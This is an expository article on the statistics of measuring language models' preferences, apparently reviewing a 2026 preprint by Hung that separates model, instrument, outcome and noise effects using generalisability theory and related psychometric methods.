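# Variance decomposition of language-model preferences: how much of a measured preference comes from the model, the instrument and the outcome

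## Why one preference score has several sources

Variance decomposition of language-model preferences is a statistical method for estimating where a measured preference comes from. Researchers measure these preferences by describing outcomes to a model, asking it to choose between them or put a price on them, and turning the answers into scores. The scores depend on the model, the outcomes the researchers picked, the form of the question, and chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. Researchers using the method put the same questions to several models in several forms, repeat each measurement, and calculate how much of the variation in scores is associated with each source.

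The outcome is the state of affairs that the preference is about, such as shutdown or free time. The instrument is the prompt format and the scoring rule that turns a model's answers into a preference score. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) tested eight models on 15 outcomes with five instruments, five times each. According to Hung, no earlier group had varied only the instrument while keeping the outcomes and models fixed.

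Decisions already depend on such measurements. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to question every model before retiring it and to publish the answers, and its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can end a distressing conversation. Hung points out that both steps presuppose some way of finding out what a model prefers. The published attempts to find out disagree with one another.

### What one instrument leaves open

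A preference score is a number for one outcome, with higher values meaning that the model is more willing to accept it. A single score means little, because a model that gives high scores to everything has not shown a preference. Preferences appear in the differences between a model's scores for different outcomes, and a claim that one model cares more about shutdown than another compares those differences across the two models. The calculation is the same whether or not a model feels anything about shutdown, so it can't settle that question.

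Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between shutdown and free time, and the model picks free time. It may favour free time however it is asked, or it may tend to pick the last option in prompts of this format, and free time came last. Asking a thousand more times in the same format gives a more precise answer but can't distinguish between these explanations. Adding more models doesn't help much either, because two models that answer differently may differ in what they favour or in how they react to the format.

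A small invented example shows what a second instrument adds. Two models, A and B, each answer through two instruments. Let *d* be a model's score for outcome 1 minus its score for outcome 2, so a positive *d* means the model favours outcome 1.

| Case | A, instrument 1 | A, instrument 2 | B, instrument 1 | B, instrument 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Reversing | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
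| Shifted | +4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

A researcher who uses only instrument 1 gets the same scores in the stable and reversing cases, +2 for A and −2 for B, a 4-point difference. A researcher who uses only instrument 2 also finds a 4-point difference in both cases. Each could publish the finding that A and B have opposite preferences. That finding is right in the stable case, but in the reversing case it is an artifact of the instrument used. Only someone who tests both models with both instruments will notice this.

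In the shifted case, instrument 1 moves both models towards outcome 1 and instrument 2 moves both towards outcome 2. The two researchers would therefore disagree about whether A has a preference, but they would still agree that A leans towards outcome 1 more than B does, and by how much.

### Splitting the spread

Variance measures the spread of a set of numbers as their average squared distance from the mean. (Estimates from a sample use a slightly different divisor.) In the stable case every value lies 2 points from the mean of zero, so the variance is 4. The variance is also 4 in the reversing case, so distinguishing the two cases requires splitting the total into the parts that come from each source.

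A main effect is the average difference that goes with one factor, whatever the levels of the others. An interaction is what remains in a combination after the main effects have had their say: it is present when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For model *m* and instrument *i*,

*d*(*m*,*i*) = overall mean + model effect + instrument effect + model-by-instrument interaction + noise.

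For model A on instrument 1, leaving out noise, the stable case gives 0 + 2 + 0 + 0. The reversing case gives 0 + 0 + 0 + 2, because A and B each average zero over the two instruments, so the model effect is zero. The shifted case gives 0 + 2 + 2 + 0. The model therefore accounts for all of the variance in the stable case, and the interaction accounts for all of it in the reversing case. In the shifted case, the variance is 8, of which 4 comes from the model and 4 from the instrument.

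Because *d* subtracts one outcome's score from another's, anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. A model effect on *d* is therefore a model-by-outcome interaction in the original scores, meaning that the models order the outcomes differently and do so consistently across instruments. This interaction is the preference signal. The model-by-instrument interaction in *d* is a three-way interaction of model, instrument and outcome in the original scores, meaning that the differences between the models' orderings change with the instrument. The instrument effect on *d* is an instrument-by-outcome interaction in the original scores, which shifts *d* by the same amount for every model.

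The last term is replicate noise, the variation among replicates, which are repetitions of the same measurement with model, instrument and outcome unchanged. Suppose five replicates of model A on instrument 1 give +2, +3, +1, +2 and +2. Their mean is +2, and it would change little if the researcher ran them again. If they instead give +6, −3, +4, −2 and +5, the mean is still +2, but another five could plausibly average below zero. With only one answer per combination of model, instrument and outcome, a researcher could not distinguish the reversing case from two models that answer erratically.

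### Crossed, nested, random, fixed

In a crossed design, every instrument measures every model's preference for every outcome. A factor is nested when each of its levels occurs within only one level of another factor. Hung's replicates are nested because the third repetition for one model on one instrument does not correspond to the third repetition for another model.

Replicates can be nested within models without harm, but when instruments are nested within models, differences between the models can't be separated from differences between the instruments. Suppose one laboratory tests only A, with instrument 1, and another tests only B, with instrument 2. In the reversing case they report +2 and +2, and the models seem to agree perfectly. In the shifted case they report +4 and −4, a difference of 8, which is twice the true difference. If the laboratories had swapped instruments, both would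 have reported zero in the shifted case. The same problem arises when a reader compares two published studies that used different models and different instruments.

Whether a factor is random or fixed depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. The levels of a random factor represent a larger set, as five instruments might represent all the reasonable ways of asking. If a factor is fixed, the researcher draws conclusions only about the levels studied. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, illustrate the choice with body weight. One investigator may want a conclusion that holds for any weighing machine, observer and time of day. Another, who will use the same machine throughout a study, does not need to generalise over machines.

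The choice determines what counts as error. Gleser and colleagues show that when an investigator fixes a single condition of measurement, the interaction between persons and that condition counts entirely as signal instead of error. If the investigator fixes several conditions and averages over them, the interaction's contribution to the signal is divided by the number of conditions. So a company that will only ever question its models through one interview script can treat A's +2 in the reversing case as a fact about how A responds to that script, but not as evidence that A prefers outcome 1 regardless of the script.

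Hung treats both models and instruments as random, which is the right choice for a question about preferences in general. But there is no list of all possible instruments from which to draw five, and Hung describes the eight models as a convenience roster and treating them as random as a compromise. The estimates therefore generalize to other models and instruments only to the extent that those in the study are typical.

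### One error term or several

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) presents its theory as a response to the crudeness of that single term. A person's score might have been different with another version of the test, on another day or with another tester, and each of these is a separate source of error.

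Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on generalisability theory in 1963. The early papers dealt with one facet, meaning a condition of measurement that varies, such as the tester or, with language models, the instrument. Gleser and colleagues (1965) extended the mathematics to several facets at once. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972) gave the full treatment. Most researchers date the theory from that book, according to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), although most of the research behind it was done in the 1960s.

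A measurement is a sample from many observations that would have served as well. People read a child's intelligence score in the same way whichever form of the test the child took, whoever gave it and on whatever day, so they treat one observation as representative of the rest. The universe score is the average over all acceptable observations. Reliability is then how accurately one can infer the universe score from the few observations in hand, and the generalisability coefficient is the ratio that measures this accuracy. If the two instruments in the invented example were the only acceptable ones, the universe value of *d* in the reversing case would be zero for both models, and each single-instrument study would be wrong about both.

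Shavelson and Webb give an example that shows why it helps to estimate sources of error separately. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The estimated variance was 1.84 for differences between survivors, which the investigators wanted to measure. The survivor-by-interviewer interaction was almost as large, at 1.82, while the survivor-by-rater interaction was only 0.27 and the residual was 1.58. Which survivors appeared most anxious therefore depended heavily on who interviewed them and rather little on who scored the interviews. From a single error figure, the investigators could not have known that adding interviewers would improve the study more than adding raters.

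The interviewers correspond to the instruments used on language models. But a survivor has one anxiety score, whereas a model has a profile of scores, one for each outcome. Hung measures this profile, so the interaction that threatens the measurement involves three factors (model, instrument and outcome) instead of two.

### Persons, traits and methods

The method also grew out of a dispute about what tests measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test combines a trait with a method, and that either can cause systematic differences in people's scores. To separate the two, an investigator has to measure more than one trait by more than one method. The matrix in their title contains the correlations between all the trait-method pairs.

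Their examples are mostly discouraging. In one set of data from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Peer ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of courtesy, but only at 0.12 with the association test's measure of honesty. Together, these correlations suggest that children gave good marks on every trait to the classmates they liked. Someone with only the peer ratings might have concluded instead that honest children are courteous.

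Campbell and Fiske also distinguish reliability, which is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, which is agreement between two very different ones, with a continuum in between. Five replicates on one instrument test reliability, and a model that passes easily may only be answering one prompt format consistently. Agreement across instruments is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how different the instruments are. Two formats with almost the same question will agree simply because they are similar.

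The matrix is a set of correlations, and researchers at first judged it by inspection. Guilford had proposed an analysis-of-variance treatment in 1954, and Stanley (1961), in *Analysis of Unreplicated Three-Way Classifications*, showed how the average correlations relate to the mean squares of a design that crosses persons, traits and methods. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, illustrate this with job-performance ratings, with five raters as the methods and four dimensions of performance as the traits. Correlations between ratings that shared neither rater nor dimension averaged 0.29, which is the share of variance due to persons in general. Correlations between ratings that shared only the rater averaged 0.52, so the person-by-method share is 0.52 − 0.29 = 0.23. Correlations between ratings that shared only the dimension averaged 0.42, so the person-by-trait share is 0.42 − 0.29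 = 0.13. The remaining 0.35 (calculated here from the rounded published values) combines the three-way interaction with measurement error.

The same analysis applies to language models, with models in place of persons, outcomes in place of traits and instruments in place of methods. The person-by-trait interaction becomes the preference signal. The person-by-method interaction, which in the ratings example is a rater's tendency to mark a person up or down on everything, becomes a model's tendency to score high on every outcome under one instrument. That tendency drops out of *d* and does not affect the preference ordering. The three-way interaction between model, outcome and instrument can distort the ordering, and the older studies usually could not isolate it. Schmitt and Stults note that without repeated measurements it has to serve as the error term.

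Their second reservation is about the assumption in Stanley's derivation that persons, traits and methods are all random. They find it defensible for persons but unlikely to hold for traits and methods in most applied work. When the persons are language models, the assumption is doubtful for them too. Hung's roster has eight models, two of which share base weights, whereas Campbell and Fiske's best data set had 124 people.

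The multitrait-multimethod idea has also recently reached language-model evaluation by another route. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) treat paraphrase, persona, language and conversation length as methods, and argue that benchmarks often report an effect of wording as a property of the model. Their basic equation adds a trait term, a method term and random error. The method term would have to vary by model to describe the reversing case. Estimating it would then require repeated answers from every model through every instrument, which the psychologists' data often lacked.

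## The crossed design and the five ways of asking

Hung collected such repeated answers for eight models, 15 outcomes and five instruments, with five replicates of each combination. This design allows for 8 × 15 × 5 × 5 = 3,000 scores, though some are missing because models refused or gave unusable answers. Most scores are calculated from several answers, so the scores come from 11,400 calls to the models, which Hung counts as scored elicitations.

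### Why nobody could compare the earlier findings

Hung took most of the wording from earlier studies, each of which had its own way of asking.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most confident claim, that large models have coherent preferences and that coherence grows with scale. It described 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. It then tested whether a single scale of utilities, with a number for each outcome, could account for a model's choices. This worked better for larger models. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, but z over x) fell below 1 per cent.

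*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) used a game instead. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with the goal of maximising points. All nine models tested picked 3 every time when nothing else was at stake. The researchers then attached pain to option 3 or pleasure to option 2 and varied the intensity, stating it in either numbers or words. Four models made at least one trade-off, meaning that most answers switched away from option 3 once the intensity passed some threshold. GPT-4o gave up points to avoid pain when the prompt stated the intensity in numbers, but made no clear switch when the prompt used words. The researchers did not compare the numerical and verbal scales quantitatively, because the scales have different numbers of steps.

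Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with things that could happen to an AI system: shutdown, deletion, human oversight, free time, restricted capabilities and less computing power. Of the 48 combinations of eight models and six categories, only five (10.4 per cent) met the standard for coherent preferences, and 26 (54.2 per cent) showed no trade-off.

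Mazeika and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, but they mean something different by coherence. They tested whether a single scale fits a model's choices among hundreds of outcomes. Mikaelson and colleagues took one outcome at a time and tested whether the model's answers change substantially, and without reversals, as that outcome becomes more intense. A model could therefore pass the first test and fail the second. GPT-4o's answers about restricted capabilities moved by 90 percentage points across the intensity scale, but Mikaelson and colleagues still classed this as a weak trade-off because the movement was not steady.

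*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what three Claude models said with what they did. It first asked each model what it would most like to talk about, then let it wander through four virtual rooms containing letters to answer. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. An even spread would make letters on favourite topics 25 per cent of what a model read. The actual share was 42 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 55 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so words and behaviour matched in two of the three models. The match weakened when the criticism room paid ten times as many coins as the favourite room, with the share falling to 25 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 33 per cent for Opus 4.

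A second experiment by Tagliabue and Dung used a questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, with totals between 42 and 294. Adding a formatting instruction or an unrelated task changed most of the totals. On the same statements, Opus 4 averaged 178 normally and 204 when it had to put its answer in a code block. Within each version of the prompt, its answers were consistent with one another.

Hung overstates slightly in saying that any two of these studies differ in models, outcomes, instruments and date all at once. Mikaelson and colleagues used nearly the same game as Keeling and colleagues, and both groups tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But they asked about different outcomes, so we can learn something about pain and shutdown by comparing them, and very little about ways of asking. Mazeika and colleagues found coherence where Mikaelson and colleagues mostly did not. The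 difference could come from the models, the outcomes, the prompts or the definition of coherence, and we can't tell which.

### Eight models and 15 outcomes

Hung's roster has three Western models with closed weights (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro), two Western models with open weights, which anyone can download (Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3), and three Chinese models with open weights (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Hermes and Llama share base weights and differ only in later training. There is no closed Chinese model. Comparing closed and open models within the Western group keeps origin constant, and comparing Western and Chinese models within the open group keeps openness constant, but each comparison is between just two models and three.

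Before the main run, Hung asked each model 50 trial questions and would admit any model that engaged with at least half. All eight passed, but Claude, Hermes and Llama later dropped out of the main analysis because too many of their scores were missing.

The 15 outcomes fall into four clusters. The table also shows where their wording came from.

| Cluster | Verbatim | Slot-filled | Newly written |
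|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Shutdown | Weight deletion | Retirement timing; properties of a successor model |
| Autonomy | Compute reduction; human oversight | Capability restriction | Exiting a distressing interaction |
| Experience | Free time | Engaging work; repetitive work; criticism | |
| Identity | | | Memory across conversations; running as parallel instances; which aspect of itself to preserve |

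The four verbatim items copy published prompts from Mikaelson and colleagues word for word. For the slot-filled items, Hung kept a published template and changed only the outcome described in it. The three work-related slot-filled items draw on Tagliabue and Dung's rooms. Hung wrote the new items, basing each on a concern that Anthropic or AI-welfare researchers had documented.

Hung uses the templates of earlier studies "verbatim" but tests them on mostly new content, so it doesn't repeat those studies. For example, a shutdown prompt from the points game has to be rewritten before it can serve as one side of a forced choice. Of the 75 combinations of fifteen outcomes and five instruments, at most four can match a published prompt from start to finish (calculated here).

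Reusing a prompt's wording can also reproduce its errors. The capability-restriction prompt that Mikaelson and colleagues print defines the ends of its scale as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable, apparently left over from their shutdown prompt. A model that takes this literally is rating shutdown instead of capability restriction.

### Turning choices into utilities

The first instrument is forced choice. The template, from Mazeika and colleagues, describes two states of the world as options A and B, and the model answers with the letter of the one it would prefer. Hung wrote the prompt for the second instrument, self-prediction, in which the model predicts its answer to a forced choice it is about to make. This score also measures preference, because it depends on which outcome the model predicts it will choose and not on whether the prediction is right.

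Both instruments produce a pile of choices, and a Thurstonian model turns the pile into one number per outcome. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. The utility of outcome *x* follows a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

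P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Φ(0) is 0.5, so outcomes with equal means split the choices evenly.

Suppose free time has a mean of 1, criticism 0 and shutdown −1, each with a variance of 0.5, so the square root in the formula equals 1. The language model then picks free time over criticism with probability Φ(1), about 84 per cent, and criticism over shutdown with the same probability. The formula also implies that it picks free time over shutdown with probability Φ(2), about 98 per cent. If it picks free time over shutdown only half the time, no set of utilities can reproduce all three results, which is why Mazeika and colleagues can treat the fit as a measure of coherence. In practice, the researcher starts with the choices, searches for the means and variances that fit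 them best, and uses the means as the scores.

Adding 10 to every mean changes none of these probabilities. A Thurstonian utility therefore places an outcome only relative to the others in the set and has no natural zero. A score of −1 for shutdown could mean that the model would give up a lot to avoid it, or that the model likes every outcome in the set and likes shutdown least.

Fifteen outcomes make 105 possible pairs. Hung used a fixed, balanced selection of 30 comparisons for each fit, so each outcome appears in only four of them. Forced choice took 60 calls per fit and self-prediction took 30 (calculated here from the published call counts), which would be consistent with presenting each forced-choice pair in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues do swap the order. A model that always answers B then chooses each outcome half the time, and the fit treats it as indifferent rather than as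 preferring whichever outcome came last.

### Turning a ramp into a switch point

Two more instruments use the points game. Hung calls them intensity ramps because the stated intensity of the outcome rises from prompt to prompt. In the numerical ramp, option 3 still earns the most points but also leads to, for example, a shutdown with intensity 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The verbal ramp replaces the numbers with words such as "mild" and "intense". The score is the switch point, the intensity at which the model stops choosing option 3.

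Keeling and colleagues and Mikaelson and colleagues estimated switch points with logistic regression. They fitted a curve for the probability of taking the points at each level,

logit P(points) = β₀ + β₁ × level,

and solved for the level at which the probability is one half, which is −β₀/β₁. (The logit is the logarithm of the odds.) For GPT-4o and deletion the slope was −0.95 and the switch point 3.89, a sensible place on a scale that ends at 10. The method breaks down when a model hardly changes its answer. For GPT-5 and free time, the slope was −0.10 and the switch point 58.23, far beyond the end of the scale, and where a model gave the same answer at every level there was no curve to fit.

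Hung chose the Spearman-Kärber estimator because it keeps more scores when a model never switches. It comes from drug testing, where the question is at what dose the subjects respond. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₖ be the levels in ascending order and *p*ᵢ the share of answers at level *i* that decline the points. In its standard form, with *p* running from 0 at the lowest level to 1 at the highest, the estimate is

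switch point = Σ (*p*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ) × (*x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₊₁)/2.

Each difference in *p* is the share of answers that switched between two neighbouring levels, and the formula places those switches halfway between the two levels. Here is an invented ramp with five levels and five answers at each.

| Interval | Share declining, start to end | Share switching | Midpoint | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
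| 4 to 6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 |

The products add up to a switch point of 6.2.

Hung scored each replicate separately. The numerical ramp took 3,000 calls for 600 scores, which is five calls per score, or one answer per level (calculated here), so every *p* is 0 or 1. A model that takes the points at levels 2 and 4 and declines them from 6 upwards has the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a switch point of 5. A model that declines the points at 4, takes them at 6 and declines them again from 8 upwards has the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the formula gives it the same score, 3 − 5 + 7 = 5. With evenly spaced levels, the estimator in effect counts how many times the model declined, not the levels at which it declined. Mikaelson and colleagues would class the second pattern as unstable, but in Hung's data the instability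 can appear only as variation among replicates, if at all.

A model that never declines breaks the condition that *p* ends at 1. The usual remedy is to assume it would have declined at the next level up, here 12, which gives a switch point of 11. By the same reasoning, a model that already declines at level 2 gets a switch point of 1. Hung does not say how the study handled these two cases. With this remedy, each replicate on the invented ramp can produce only six scores: 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

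The verbal ramp is coarser still, at four calls per score by the same arithmetic. It also depends on the model putting the words in the intended order, which a model may not do. When Keeling and colleagues offered Command R+ pleasure in return for giving up a point, it accepted most often for "extremely mild" pleasure and went back to the points for "mild". When points came with pain, it gave them up as the descriptions grew worse, but took them again when the pain was "excruciating".

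Four of the 15 outcomes don't come in intensities, so their scales vary a probability, a delay, a duration or a count instead. A prompt can make a shutdown longer or a deletion more probable, but "mild" deletion means nothing. Hung accepts that words like "mild" cannot grade these outcomes properly, and therefore decided in advance to report every main estimate both with and without those four outcomes.

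### Asking for the price directly

The fifth instrument asks the model for an exchange rate, the rate at which it would trade one outcome against another. The idea comes from Mazeika and colleagues, but they never put the question to a model. They had models choose between different quantities of various goods, fitted a curve to the utilities of each good,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

and worked out which quantities of two goods had the same utility. This is how they arrived at their best-known example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model, if asked outright, may deny valuing one country's people above another's. By asking outright, Hung uses an instrument that its inspiration gives reason to expect will behave differently.

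The score is the logarithm of the rate, which makes opposite answers symmetrical. If one answer values the first outcome at four times the second and another values it at a quarter of the second, the average rate is 2.125, as if the model favoured the first outcome. The natural logarithms are +1.39 and −1.39, which cancel. Zero has no logarithm, so an answer of zero needs a separate rule, and every scored answer from Claude on this instrument was exactly zero.

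### Pointing every score in the same direction

The analysis makes sense only if a high score means greater willingness to accept the outcome on every instrument.

On the ramps, a high switch point means opposite things in the shutdown and free-time prompts. In the shutdown prompt, the shutdown comes with option 3, so a model that keeps taking the points up to level 9 is accepting long shutdowns. In the free-time prompt, the free time comes with option 2, so a model that does the same is turning down long breaks. The analyst therefore has to flip the free-time score so that a high score means acceptance in both prompts.

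Suppose the analyst forgets to flip the sign of instrument 2. In the stable case of the earlier example, model A scored +2 and model B scored −2 on both instruments. With the sign wrong, A scores +2 on instrument 1 and −2 on instrument 2, and B scores the reverse. These are the same numbers as in the reversing case, where the models' preferences depended entirely on the instrument, so the analyst cannot tell from the scores alone whether the instruments disagree or a sign is wrong.

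Adding instruments dilutes a sign error less than one might expect. Suppose five noiseless instruments would agree perfectly, except that one has the wrong sign. Six of the ten possible pairs still agree, and four are exact opposites. The preference signal is the average agreement over pairs, so it falls from 1 to (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 moves into the three-way component. Instrument dependence, the three-way component as a share of its sum with the preference signal, rises from 0 to 0.8 (calculated here for this invented case). Hung's main result is an instrument dependence of 0.876, so a single undetected sign error would be serious.

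Before the run, Hung predicted that all the correlations between instruments would be positive and ruled that a sign error and a real disagreement must not be reported as the same thing. Two of the ten correlations came out negative, both involving the verbal ramp. Hung reads them as disagreement, because an audit before data collection had checked the direction of every score. The audit found one inversion, in the exchange-rate instrument, which Hung corrected before making any calls with it. But Hung concedes that the audit does not rule out an error in the verbal ramp, whose favourable wording was new. Keeling and colleagues print a favourable version, with pleasure graded in eight steps from "extremely mild" to "exhilarating", although the explanation given for the new wording is that the source had only an unfavourable one. Running their version alongside Hung's would be a simple way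 to check for such an error.

Such an error is unlikely to explain the main result by itself. If the verbal ramp were simply reversed and the other instruments agreed, leaving it out would remove most of the instrument dependence. Hung left out each instrument in turn, and the figure never fell below 0.813.

Checking the signs of the scores would not remove another problem, which arises when a model ignores the added consequences and always takes the points, as the prompt tells it to. Such a model never switches, whether the prompt concerns shutdown or free time. If the free-time score is simply reversed, the model gets the highest possible score for shutdown and the lowest possible for free time, so it appears to want shutdown and dislike free time. Such models exist. Mikaelson and colleagues noticed that the Claude models strongly resisted giving up option 3. If every model did this, their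 scores would all shift equally and comparisons between models would not change. If only some do, the behaviour adds to the three-way component, and the disagreement between ramps and forced choice would partly reflect how closely each model follows the rules of a game. Hung states the direction of the scores but not how the analysis treats models that never switch on a favourable outcome.

### What Hung planned and did not run

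Hung designed seven instruments for preferences and one for the model's current state. Hung never built one of the seven, a behavioural task in which options carry costs or rewards. The state scale, adapted from the same family of wellbeing questionnaires that Tagliabue and Dung used, was under licence, and Hung could not obtain it in time. A retirement interview modelled on Anthropic's commitment ran for 128 calls, but it produced transcripts without a score for each outcome, so the decomposition excludes it.

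The most important gap in the design is the missing behavioural task, without which it cannot compare models' statements with their behaviour. Tagliabue and Dung made that comparison and found agreement in two models. Campbell and Fiske wanted agreement between methods that are as different as possible, but all five remaining instruments put a single written question to a model and collect a letter, a digit or a rate. Two of them, forced choice and self-prediction, agree so closely that Hung suggests treating them as one.

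Hung had also meant to vary the deployment context, the entity that the outcome happens to, and minor details of wording, but kept each at a single level. Trhlik and colleagues varied the deployment context in a separate study. The entity can be ambiguous, since a question about "you" might refer to the model, to one running copy or to the character it plays. Because each instrument has only one wording, wording is nested within instrument, and their effects can't be separated. If a paraphrase of the forced-choice prompt moved the scores as much as a switch to the numerical ramp, Hung's data would not show it. Opus 4's response to a code block suggests this is a real possibility.

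Hung planned to test whether the 10.4 per cent coherence rate would hold for newer and Chinese models, and collected the answers to the original prompts but did not get as far as computing the statistic.

### The standing of the study

The study is a single-author preprint. Hung carried it out with Apart Research at the Digital Minds Research Sprint in August 2026. The gaps just described reflect the speed of the work, as does the data collection. All 11,528 calls, including interviews, took 102 minutes and went through one gateway, OpenRouter, so any peculiarity of that gateway or that day is part of the results. But Hung ordered the calls so that every combination received its first replicate before any received its second. If the money had run out, the study would have lost whole replicates rather than scattered data points.

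Hung recorded the predictions and the main rules of analysis in the project's own repository before the run began on 12 August. This is better than choosing them after seeing the results but weaker than using a public registry, where a third party holds the record. Hung says that it is not public preregistration. Hung also used Claude Code, a programming tool built on one of the model families under test, to help with the design, the elicitation and the charts, and reports checking all results against the raw responses.

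Hung describes the repository as containing the prompt templates, the analysis code and every raw response. Another researcher could use those files, instead of new model queries, to check the direction of the verbal ramp and the treatment of models that never switch.

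## Putting scores from different scales on one footing

Hung's five instruments produce three kinds of number. A Thurstonian utility usually lies within a few units of zero, a switch point lies within its ramp, and the logarithm of an exchange rate has no fixed range. Analysis of variance uses squared distances, so an instrument with larger numbers carries more weight, whatever the models answered. Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, list the lack of comparable units across scales among the general difficulties of comparing profiles.

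Suppose two instruments agree perfectly about how the models' orderings differ, but those differences have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1 on the utility scale and 3 on a ramp from 0 to 10. An analysis of the raw scores gives a preference signal of 3 and a three-way component of 2, by a formula explained below. Instrument dependence is then 2/5 = 0.4, even though the instruments agree. If the researcher relabels the ramp to run from 0 to 100 and every model switches at the same relative point, the preferences stay the same, but the standard deviation becomes 30 and instrument dependence rises to 0.93.

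### Standardising within a slab

Hung deals with this by standardising within each slab. A slab contains all the scores of one model on one instrument, which here means 15 outcomes times five replicates, or 75 scores. Each score *x* becomes

*z* = (*x* − slab mean) / slab standard deviation.

Here is an invented slab of switch points with three outcomes and two replicates.

| Outcome | Score 1 | Score 2 | Standard score 1 | Standard score 2 | Average standard score |
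|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 9 | 5 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Criticism | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The slab mean is 5. The squared distances from it add up to 24, an average of 4 over the six scores, so the standard deviation is 2. Subtracting each slab's mean from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation gives every slab a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Utilities, switch points and log rates can then be analyzed together.

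Hung does not state whether the standard deviation covers all 75 scores in a slab or only the 15 averages over replicates. The difference matters because only the 75 scores include the full replicate noise. The published variance components show that Hung used all 75. If the 75 scores in a slab have a variance of exactly 1, their squares add up to 75, or 1,875 over the 25 slabs of the main analysis. The published components, converted back into sums of squares, add up to 1,875.2 (calculated here from rounded published values).

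### Elevation, scatter and shape

Cronbach and Gleser divided a profile into three parts, an idea that *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980) traces to Cattell in 1949. Elevation is the average of the scores, scatter is how widely they spread around that average, and shape is the remaining information, which Budescu defines as the rank order. Four invented models, with no replicate noise, show what standardising does to each part.

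| Model | Free time | Criticism | Shutdown | Elevation | Scatter | Standard scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.63 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Q | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1.63 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| R | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.27 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| T | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1.63 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

Q accepts every outcome more readily than P does, and R distinguishes more sharply between the outcomes, but standardising gives all three the same scores. Only T's scores still differ, because T ranks the outcomes in the opposite order.

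Cronbach and Gleser measured the distance between two profiles by adding up the squared differences between corresponding scores. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, a study of Spanish adolescents, uses three versions of this distance. The first uses raw scores and reflects differences in elevation, scatter and shape. The second centres each profile on its own mean, which removes elevation. The third standardises each profile, which also removes scatter. The three distances are 12, 0 and 0 from P to Q, 8, 8 and 0 from P to R, and 32, 32 and 12 from P to T.

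The choice of version can change a finding. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* followed students through their college years. By raw or centred scores, 50 to 51 per cent of them showed a notable change in their profile on five broad traits. By standardised scores only 35 per cent did, so much of the apparent change was not in the profile's shape. With ten narrower traits, though, about half the students showed a notable change by every version. How much change standardising removes depends on the data, and a researcher can find out only by comparing standardised scores with raw or centred ones.

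In Hung's analysis, every slab has a mean of zero, so every model and every instrument does too. The model, instrument and model-by-instrument effects therefore vanish by construction. Their raw estimates come out slightly negative, for reasons covered in a later section. Hung reports all three components as zero and warns that this is not evidence that they contribute nothing.

The study therefore can't compare how averse the models are overall. If GPT gave up points at the start of the ramp for every unpleasant outcome and Kimi held out until the end, their standardised scores could still be the same. Forced choice and self-prediction lose nothing through standardising, because their utilities never recorded elevation. The ramps do lose information about elevation, but part of it may only reflect how strictly a model follows the rules of the points game, and removing that part may help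 someone who wants to compare orderings.

Losing scatter is a bigger problem, because scatter carries information about strength of preference. A model picks the better of two outcomes almost every time if their utilities are far apart, but only slightly more than half the time if they are close together. Standardising would give a model with strong preferences and a nearly indifferent one the same spread if there were no noise. In practice, most of the variation in the nearly indifferent model's slab is random, so its average profile stays flatter.

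### Noise inside the standard deviation

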